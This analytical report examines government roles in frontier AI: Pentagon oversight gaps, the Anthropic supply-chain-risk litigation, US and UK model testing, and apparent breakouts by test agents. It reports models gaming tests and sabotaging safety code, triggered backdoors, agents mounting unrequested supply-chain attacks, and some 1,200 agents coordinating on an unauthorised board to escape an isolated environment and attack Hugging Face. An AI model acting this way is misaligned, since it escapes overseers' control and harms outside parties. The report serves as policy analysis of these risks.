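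The contract also shows that a military can make such a request while spending little. At $100 million a year, it would be about 0.2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. A military that paid for most of a lab's scaling could presumably ask for much more, and the lab would find it harder to refuse.

### What the Government Accountability Office found

The Pentagon's approach to trustworthy AI, which it calls "Responsible AI", is based on ethical principles and on six tenets from a 2021 memo, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed this work in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one use each, such as automatic target recognition.

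| Answer | Officials, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements did not match the tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment | 3 |

The table follows KJZZ's account. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives a harsher reading of the second answer, that none of the requirements matched the tenets in those four cases. Most officials said they had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Finding a risk can be a good sign, because a team that looked carefully would probably find some. It is more worrying that three officials did not know about monitoring, since a system's behaviour can change when its software or the enemy changes.

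Ten projects are under 3% of the total. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, the true share of projects with unclear monitoring could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The survey shows that the gaps exist, but not how common they are.

The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganised. By April, 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A working council, where different parts of the department were supposed to solve problems together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of the ten parts of the department that GAO surveyed said they had problems in that period that more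 cooperation could have eased.

The January strategy cannot have caused all of this, because the council stopped meeting more than a year earlier. But the strategy adds new systems to a weak checking process. In September three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that the Pentagon seemed to put rapid adoption ahead of governance.

The offices' structure makes matters worse. The responsible-AI office is a division of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which describes its job as accelerating the adoption of AI and lists speed first among its methods. The same organisation therefore promotes AI and checks it, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. The CDAO used to report to the deputy secretary of defense but now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also sets up the board that waives requirements.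 Andrew Mapes, an official there, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had helped the office move faster. Rickover's successors, by contrast, can take a concern about a reactor directly to either of two secretaries.

GAO argued that soldiers adopt AI faster when they can trust it. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Military Times that responsible AI and AI that works in operations should be considered the same thing. The US Navy's experience with reactors supports this idea, but its engineers had decades to learn what made a reactor reliable. GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon accepted both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

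The GAO review is an advantage of state funding. Congress asked for it, and GAO questioned officials about weapons projects and published their answers. Private labs have no equivalent auditor that answers to Congress. But GAO can only recommend changes, and a recommendation is much easier to ignore than a court order or a lost customer.

### Could military training worsen alignment?

The Pentagon's requests could also affect a model in ways that nobody asked for. Developers usually adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes the model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

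Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) discovered it and described it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave people, and others gave dangerous advice. A second model graded each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores below 30 as misaligned.

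| Model and its extra training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 0% |
| GPT-4o, secure code | 0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code | about 20% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code that the user requested for a security class | almost none |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | about 50% |

The eight questions brought out the effect strongly. On a larger set that the researchers fixed in advance, the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

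Later studies confirmed the effect but found very different rates. Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. But Dickson (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, trained nine openly available models on insecure code and found a rate of only 0.7%, up from 0.07% before training. Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore a misaligned model, though a developer would have to notice the problem first.

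The comparison with the security class matters most for a military model. The code had the same kind of security holes in both cases, but the model became broadly misaligned only when its training examples showed an assistant tricking an unsuspecting user. A likely explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would give such an answer, and a deceitful assistant behaves badly elsewhere too. If so, a model trained to write attack software for a soldier who openly asks for it may stay well aligned, while training a model to mislead people, even enemies, would be riskier. These are inferences from civilian experiments that did not train models on military tasks.

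Training a model to refuse less does not seem to produce the same effect. Betley and colleagues also tested a model they had trained to comply with harmful requests. It accepted many of them but gave misaligned answers to fewer than 1% of the open questions. The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, yet gave alarming answers to harmless ones. These results are somewhat reassuring about the "minimal refusal rates" clause, but they also mean that refusal rates are a poor measure of alignment.

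*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald et al., 2026) tested models on questions written by US Army and special forces veterans. FitzGerald works for EdgeRunner AI, which sells models to the military and so has an interest in the result. Some public models refused as many as 98% of the questions. After the researchers reduced refusals in one military model, the share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, and its scores on other military tasks fell by about 2%. So an ordinary model can be nearly useless to a soldier, and a lab can change that with little loss of skill. Military task scores would not show whether the model had become less honest or harder to control.

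Misalignment can also come from rewards. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and in a later test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its wider misalignment was 75% to 90% lower. A model trained in a flawed combat simulation could similarly learn to exploit the flaws, though this too is an inference. A rushed project would have less time to find those flaws.

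Ordinary tests might miss such a problem. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code only when a trigger word appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers to the open questions about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A classified network need not act as a trigger, but if a model did behave differently there, only people with access to the network could find out. The responsible-AI division also leads the Pentagon's red-teaming of frontier models (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave), according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography of the division's chief. The division had three people in February.

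## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Hegseth's January memo aimed to end contracts in which a supplier forbids lawful military uses. Anthropic had such a contract and refused to give up two of its limits. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a risk to national security, and two federal courts have reached different conclusions about whether it could. The case tests how long a lab can refuse a government customer's demands, but Anthropic got nearly all its revenue elsewhere, an advantage a state-funded lab would lack.

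### The contract and the ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin listed these facts, and most of those that follow, as undisputed in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

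Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and hack enemy networks. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), they also allowed weapons development. They prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing them.

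In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From December, Dario Amodei argued about these by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also thought that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

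Two incidents worried the Pentagon. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders proposed in December that the military could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Later, in a conversation with a software supplier, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The government's records do not show what troubled the executive, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

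On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

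Hegseth never carried out the Defense Production Act threat, and no court has decided whether the act could make a lab drop a contract term or retrain a model. Lin found the two threats inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. They are easier to reconcile if the Pentagon feared an unreliable product, because a product can be both essential and unreliable. But if the Pentagon feared sabotage, as its lawyers later argued, forcing Anthropic to keep supplying the software would make little sense.

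### What the label does to a supplier

On 3 March, Hegseth used two powers against Anthropic that Congress had given agencies to keep tampered technology out of government systems. Section 3252 of Title 10, enacted in 2010, lets him exclude a supplier from military systems used for purposes such as intelligence, command and weapons. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines supply-chain risk more broadly. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and to add the ban to contractors' contracts.

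A designated company therefore loses more than its own sales to the military. A defence contractor that has built Claude into its product has to remove it or risk losing the contract. Hegseth's order of 27 February went further and would have barred a firm that sold food to the Army from using Claude for its accounts. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this wider ban.

The label had effects well beyond the Pentagon. The Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies cut Anthropic off within days. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic was suing for relief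 and so had reason to estimate high, but even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the most the contract could bring in each year.

### Lin's judgment: punishment for speaking out

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin, a federal trial judge in California, suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 label. The challenge to the Section 4713 label went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the label because it was reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI during a war to protect one company's finances, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

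On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects from government retaliation, was a substantial reason for its punishment. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had increased as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". No official had called the two limits a security risk in the two years they had been in force. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government was also discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work.

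Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it and that the Pentagon tests each new version. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin found no evidence for this beyond the company's outspokenness, and observed that many other software suppliers could do the same.

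Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules, which require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael assessed it instead while he was negotiating the contract, and his office also oversees the Pentagon's responsible-AI staff. Hegseth's letters to Congress omitted the required discussion of milder measures, and the government's lawyers pointed out that Congress had not asked for it.

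Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as long as it did so lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision: refusals as a risk

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 label by two votes to one, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate", listed next to sabotage, implies a bad motive. The majority read it as "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It reasoned that Anthropic controls how Claude works by training it to decline certain tasks. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant.

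The majority also thought the Pentagon's fear reasonable. Claude had refused requests from government users, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in the operation abroad. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quoted Katsas's concern that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

The evidence for that concern was weaker than it sounds, because the refusals in Lin's account happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But the general concern is sound. FitzGerald and colleagues found that some public models refuse nearly all military questions. A commander cannot easily predict which requests a model will refuse.

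Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and that the act did not cover an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Kevin Frazier similarly objected in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the judges had relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described different threats.

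| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does openly limiting use count? | No, the law targets covert acts | Yes, motive does not matter |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic rejected an essential contract term |
| Failure to give notice first | Violated the company's rights | Harmless, because the result would have been the same |

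Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The majority did not dispute Lin's view that the older law requires a bad motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The rulings are harder to reconcile on why the Pentagon acted. Lin judged Trump's and Hegseth's public attacks together with the formal label, while the majority judged only the formal exclusion under Section 4713. Officials could have had a proper reason for the exclusion and an improper one for everything else. But both labels came from the same officials on the same day, and Michael's memo gave both reasons.

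Anthropic remains excluded from military contracts despite its victory in California. Lin's permanent injunction protects its other business, but the Pentagon can still require contractors not to use Claude in military work. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advised contractors that they need to act only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

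On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Samuel Morse argued that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that it would probably agree to rehear the case, but his forecast rests on only three major rulings in the executive's favour that the court has reversed since 2018.

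Every major lab trains its models to decline some requests, and if the decision stands, the majority's reading would let the Pentagon treat that training as a supply chain risk. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warned that the government could use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. The Pentagon would still have to show that an exclusion was necessary, but a lab that wanted military business would have a reason to weaken refusals in advance.

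### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a weapons budget, but neither chose Amodei. If each supplier could forbid lawful uses, military policy would depend on the opinions of whichever company had the best product, and a new chief executive could change it. The limits were also vague in borderline cases. Officers planning an operation need to know in advance whether their software will work, and they can't rely on phoning a company in the middle of a missile attack. Katsas wrote that the president and the defense secretary must balance the risks. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to this uncertainty.

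Anthropic replies that refusing to sell a product for a dangerous purpose does not decide military policy. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. A manufacturer also knows its product's faults better than a buyer does. If an engineer says that a brake will fail above a certain speed, the buyer's right to set speed limits does not make the brake safer. A limit to "lawful" uses offers less protection than it seems to, because much of the law predates AI that can combine millions of people's records.

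The engineer's argument fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance, because Anthropic can claim special knowledge of how often Claude makes mistakes. Whether the government should watch its citizens is a political question, and an AI company has no more authority on it than anyone else, although it can still decline to help. The democratic argument justifies the Pentagon buying from a more compliant supplier, but not forbidding a food company to use Claude. By the end, the government was no longer defending that order.

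### What the other companies accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised such concerns. As far as the public knows, their terms were looser than Anthropic's.

| Company | Uses it allowed | Limits it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All except two | Contract bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
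| OpenAI | All lawful uses | ChatGPT's usual refusals, and by its own account, limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons for classified work |
| Google and xAI | All lawful uses | None reported, and both removed some restrictions from their models |

The OpenAI deal is the most revealing, because the Pentagon signed it within hours of punishing Anthropic. If OpenAI won similar limits, the Pentagon could accept them, and its quarrel with Anthropic was about something else, such as the company's public defiance. That would support Lin's reading. If the limits only restate existing law, as some critics suspect, OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic had refused. The Information published an internal memo, attributed to Amodei, that called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, and OpenAI has released only parts of the contract.

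Anthropic refused to consent to two uses of Claude, but this probably did little to prevent those uses, since the Pentagon could turn to models with weaker limits. The refusal did bring the question into open court, where judges had to explain their reasoning and the government had to produce its memo. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, and another brief from former military leaders.

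### What a lab with one customer could refuse

Refusing the Pentagon's terms cost Anthropic little in direct sales. Nine months of the contract would have brought in at most $75 million, about 0.2% of the company's $33 billion revenue from January to September 2026. Investors and customers could also see that the business would survive without the contract.

Anthropic's other customers would not have protected it enough from Hegseth's wider order. Anthropic relies on Amazon and Google for computing power and many of its sales, and both also work for the military. Read literally, the order would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Lin suspended it after 27 days, before they had to make that choice. Anthropic used its commercial income to pay for the dispute, but it needed a court to keep that income.

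A government that was a lab's only customer could decline to renew the contract and would not need a supply chain label. The lab could sue if officials had cancelled because of its public criticism, but it would have to prove that motive. The government could answer that the lab had rejected an essential term, which the D.C. Circuit accepted as a lawful motive. Even if the lab won, the Pentagon might have lawfully moved its business elsewhere.

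A long dispute would also hurt the lab. Anthropic's case has lasted more than eight months and is still undecided. Anthropic had cash reserves of $132 billion in September and faces computing bills of about $70 billion over the next year. A lab with the same reserves and bills but no revenue would run out of money in under two years. Anthropic raised that money from investors who expected commercial sales, and a lab funded by annual government budgets would probably have much less.

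A state that is a lab's only customer can also depend on that lab. If the state had only one capable lab, losing it would be a disaster, and the lab's researchers could threaten to resign. The government kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos even after the designation, which suggests that a superior model gives a lab considerable bargaining power. But the more indispensable a lab became, the stronger the government's case would be for compelling it under the Defense Production Act.

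A government laboratory would have no contract to argue over, and officials could rewrite its internal limits on use. Staff could still refuse on technical grounds, and a commander who wanted working weapons might listen to evidence that a model misidentified targets. But Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable and still demanded all lawful uses. A lab dependent on him would have had little protection except the law. Congress could strengthen that protection by banning the two uses, which would exclude them from "all lawful uses" whichever company supplied the model.

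## Testing of frontier models by governments, in secret and in public

The Pentagon is a customer of the labs, while other officials test new models for dangerous abilities, ideally before release. The United States and Britain both do this testing, but they differ greatly in how much they tell the public about what they find. In 2026 both governments tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which makes it possible to compare what outsiders learned from each.

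### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the American order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how quickly AI could find and exploit software flaws. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's electronic spying and code-making agency) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a testing scheme.

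The agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring how well a model can hack, and a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross that threshold. A developer can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to pick those partners.

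The order covers only models that are good at hacking, so it would not cover a model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a pathogen or that it often disobeyed its operators. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that it covered only models with a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability. The order also does not specify what happens if the testers find something alarming, and it rules out any licensing requirement. A draft had allowed 90 days for the review, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Sacks said that "in the AI race, every day counts" and welcomed the cut to 30 days.

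Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expected companies to learn their own scores, though employees without a security clearance might not. She also noted that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Congress could still ask the GAO to audit the scheme, as it did with the Pentagon's AI projects, but intelligence agencies have long resisted GAO audits.

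CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say who took part. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The public knows that Astra went through the review because Sam Altman said so. Outsiders have learned nothing else about the process except that he called it "productive".

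### The Commerce Department's testers

A civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, was already testing models. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The firm expected the NSA's scheme to build on this work. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

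CAISI has published few full reports, and the best known are about Chinese models. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and check that claim, but CAISI's findings about unreleased American models usually reach the public only if the developer wants them to. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product. An attacker who combined them could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This is a good argument for confidential testing, because the flaws were made public only after they had been fixed.

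### The private framework of August 2026

The White House finished the voluntary part of the scheme by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to the Croatian site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, citing Axios. On 4 August officials explained the finished version to companies including those three, Meta and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

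The White House decided not to publish its AI framework. The framework covers topics such as confidentiality, protection against insiders and the handling of a company's intellectual property, and it is separate from the classified hacking tests. One official explained that the White House would not necessarily release a document just because it was unclassified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies outside the process, researchers and allied governments would have to guess at the framework's contents, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

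This secrecy is hard to justify on security grounds. The NSA has a reason to hide the questions in a hacking test, but publishing the rules on who may see a company's model would not help hackers, and it could help small developers, who have to decide whether to join a scheme without knowing its terms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from left and right wanted the document published. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported a similar worry that officials were quietly deciding which companies got a head start.

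The framework may also contain little. A Semafor columnist noted that nobody approves drugs or cars by secret methods, but suspected that the government was not hiding much, because the science of testing AI is as immature as aviation was in the 1920s. If so, publishing the framework would somewhat embarrass the White House but also bring it free advice.

### The auditors in the White House Accord

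On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to check it again. A board committee receives the reports. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the commitments in full, and none of them requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

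Each company also picks its own auditor. The accord sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warned that these meetings could raise antitrust problems, since plaintiffs have already sued the labs for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development. In early December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and would aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

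A good auditor could still be very useful in private. Financial auditors see far more than they publish, and a company that knows they are coming keeps better books. But investors also rely on the auditor's public opinion, and an auditor who signs a false one can be sued. The accord provides for no public opinion and no similar liability. It would also work badly for state-funded development, because a government laboratory has no board of directors, and the officials who received the auditor's report would be the ones who wanted the model.

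### What Britain publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests many of the same models and publishes much more. It depends on the labs' cooperation and cannot block a release. Its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview included a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute noted that no defenders were watching the simulated network, so the result did not show that Mythos could break into a well-guarded one.

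A report like that lets readers judge the result and other laboratories test it. Ten attempts are few, so the true success rate could be much lower or higher, and another laboratory could build a similar network with defenders to see whether the result held. The institute's testing software, Inspect, is free for anyone to use. Besides hacking, the institute studies persuasion. In June, Hackenburg and colleagues from the institute and Oxford University reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

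The institute also publishes bad news about models' behavior as well as their capabilities. In August it reported unsanctioned actions by AI agents on the live internet. On 28 September it published its results on Astra. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes simulated tests with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, by tampering with software the targets relied on. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

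| | American review of Astra | British tests of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| How the public heard of it | OpenAI's chief executive mentioned it | The institute published a report |
| What the testers found | Unknown | Unrequested attacks in 29.2% of runs |
| What they tested for | Hacking ability, against a classified threshold | At least hacking and staying within an assignment |
| Power to stop the release | None | None |

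The British figure needs careful interpretation because the filters were off, the targets were fake, and a simulation can encourage a model to behave in ways it otherwise wouldn't. Anyone can raise these objections because the institute described the test. The report also came more than three weeks after OpenAI had begun releasing Astra to selected customers, too late to influence the decision to release it.

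When the institute set out its approach in 2024, it said that it would publish only some of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security material, and that it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. The first results it published, that same year, identified the models only by colours. Outsiders do not see its questions on biological and chemical weapons, and they cannot tell how many worrying findings it has shown only to a lab or to British ministers. The British government still decides what to release, but it has less to protect than Washington does, because the most advanced labs are American and their failures do not embarrass Britain. The institute might treat a British state lab more gently.

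### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The company announced the breach on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, which it had been testing for hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report. Two outside groups published theirs the same day: METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be misaligned. METR had examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The table lists the main facts that became public, with a guess at what would have happened to each if the agents had belonged to a classified government programme.

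| Fact | Who made it public | In a classified programme |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Probably public, since the victim was an outsider |
| They were OpenAI's agents | OpenAI | Probably secret, at least officially |
| About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 joined the attack | METR | Secret |
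| The agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers | METR | Secret |
| OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks | OpenAI | Secret |

The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, supports the first two guesses. Private security researchers discovered it in 2010 and worked out what it did by taking its code apart. Journalists later reported that the United States and Israel had built it, but neither government has officially confirmed this. Outsiders can often reconstruct an attack from what it leaves on the victim's machines, but they would struggle to learn why the attacker did it.

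That makes the fourth fact the hardest to replace. METR could only judge the agents' goals by studying their behaviour and reasoning, and OpenAI held those records. Their goals affect the remedy. If agents break out to steal an answer key, a developer can lock it up, but if they want to understand how the scoring works, the whole test apparatus becomes a target. Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments also suggest that a model that learns to game its tests may misbehave in other ways.

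Openness also let other labs share what they had found. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and Meta reported a breach of its own the following week, according to Nolan. Cleared engineers could in principle have shared such warnings in secret, but only through channels that already existed and included the right people at each lab. The staff at Chernobyl, for example, did not learn through any such channel what had gone wrong at Leningrad.

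The commercial record is worse than it looks. Hugging Face had already gone public when OpenAI identified the agents as its own, so silence would have been risky. Anthropic disclosed its incidents, which went back to April, only after the Hugging Face affair. OpenAI decided which investigators to let in, and METR called its own investigation brief. Nobody can say how many incidents without an outside victim remain private.

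A classified programme might also have prevented the attack. Secret networks are usually cut off from the internet, so agents on one could not have reached Hugging Face directly. That protection is strong but imperfect. Stuxnet, for example, reached an Iranian plant that had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick.

### What secrecy buys

Classified testers can use threat intelligence, which is secret knowledge of what hostile hackers and weapons programmes are trying to do. If they know which step is holding up a foreign group, they can check whether a model would help with it. Civilian testers can only guess which step to test, and publishing the question would show other groups where to look. Secrecy also stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, as Hickok acknowledged, and keeps developers from training models on the test questions.

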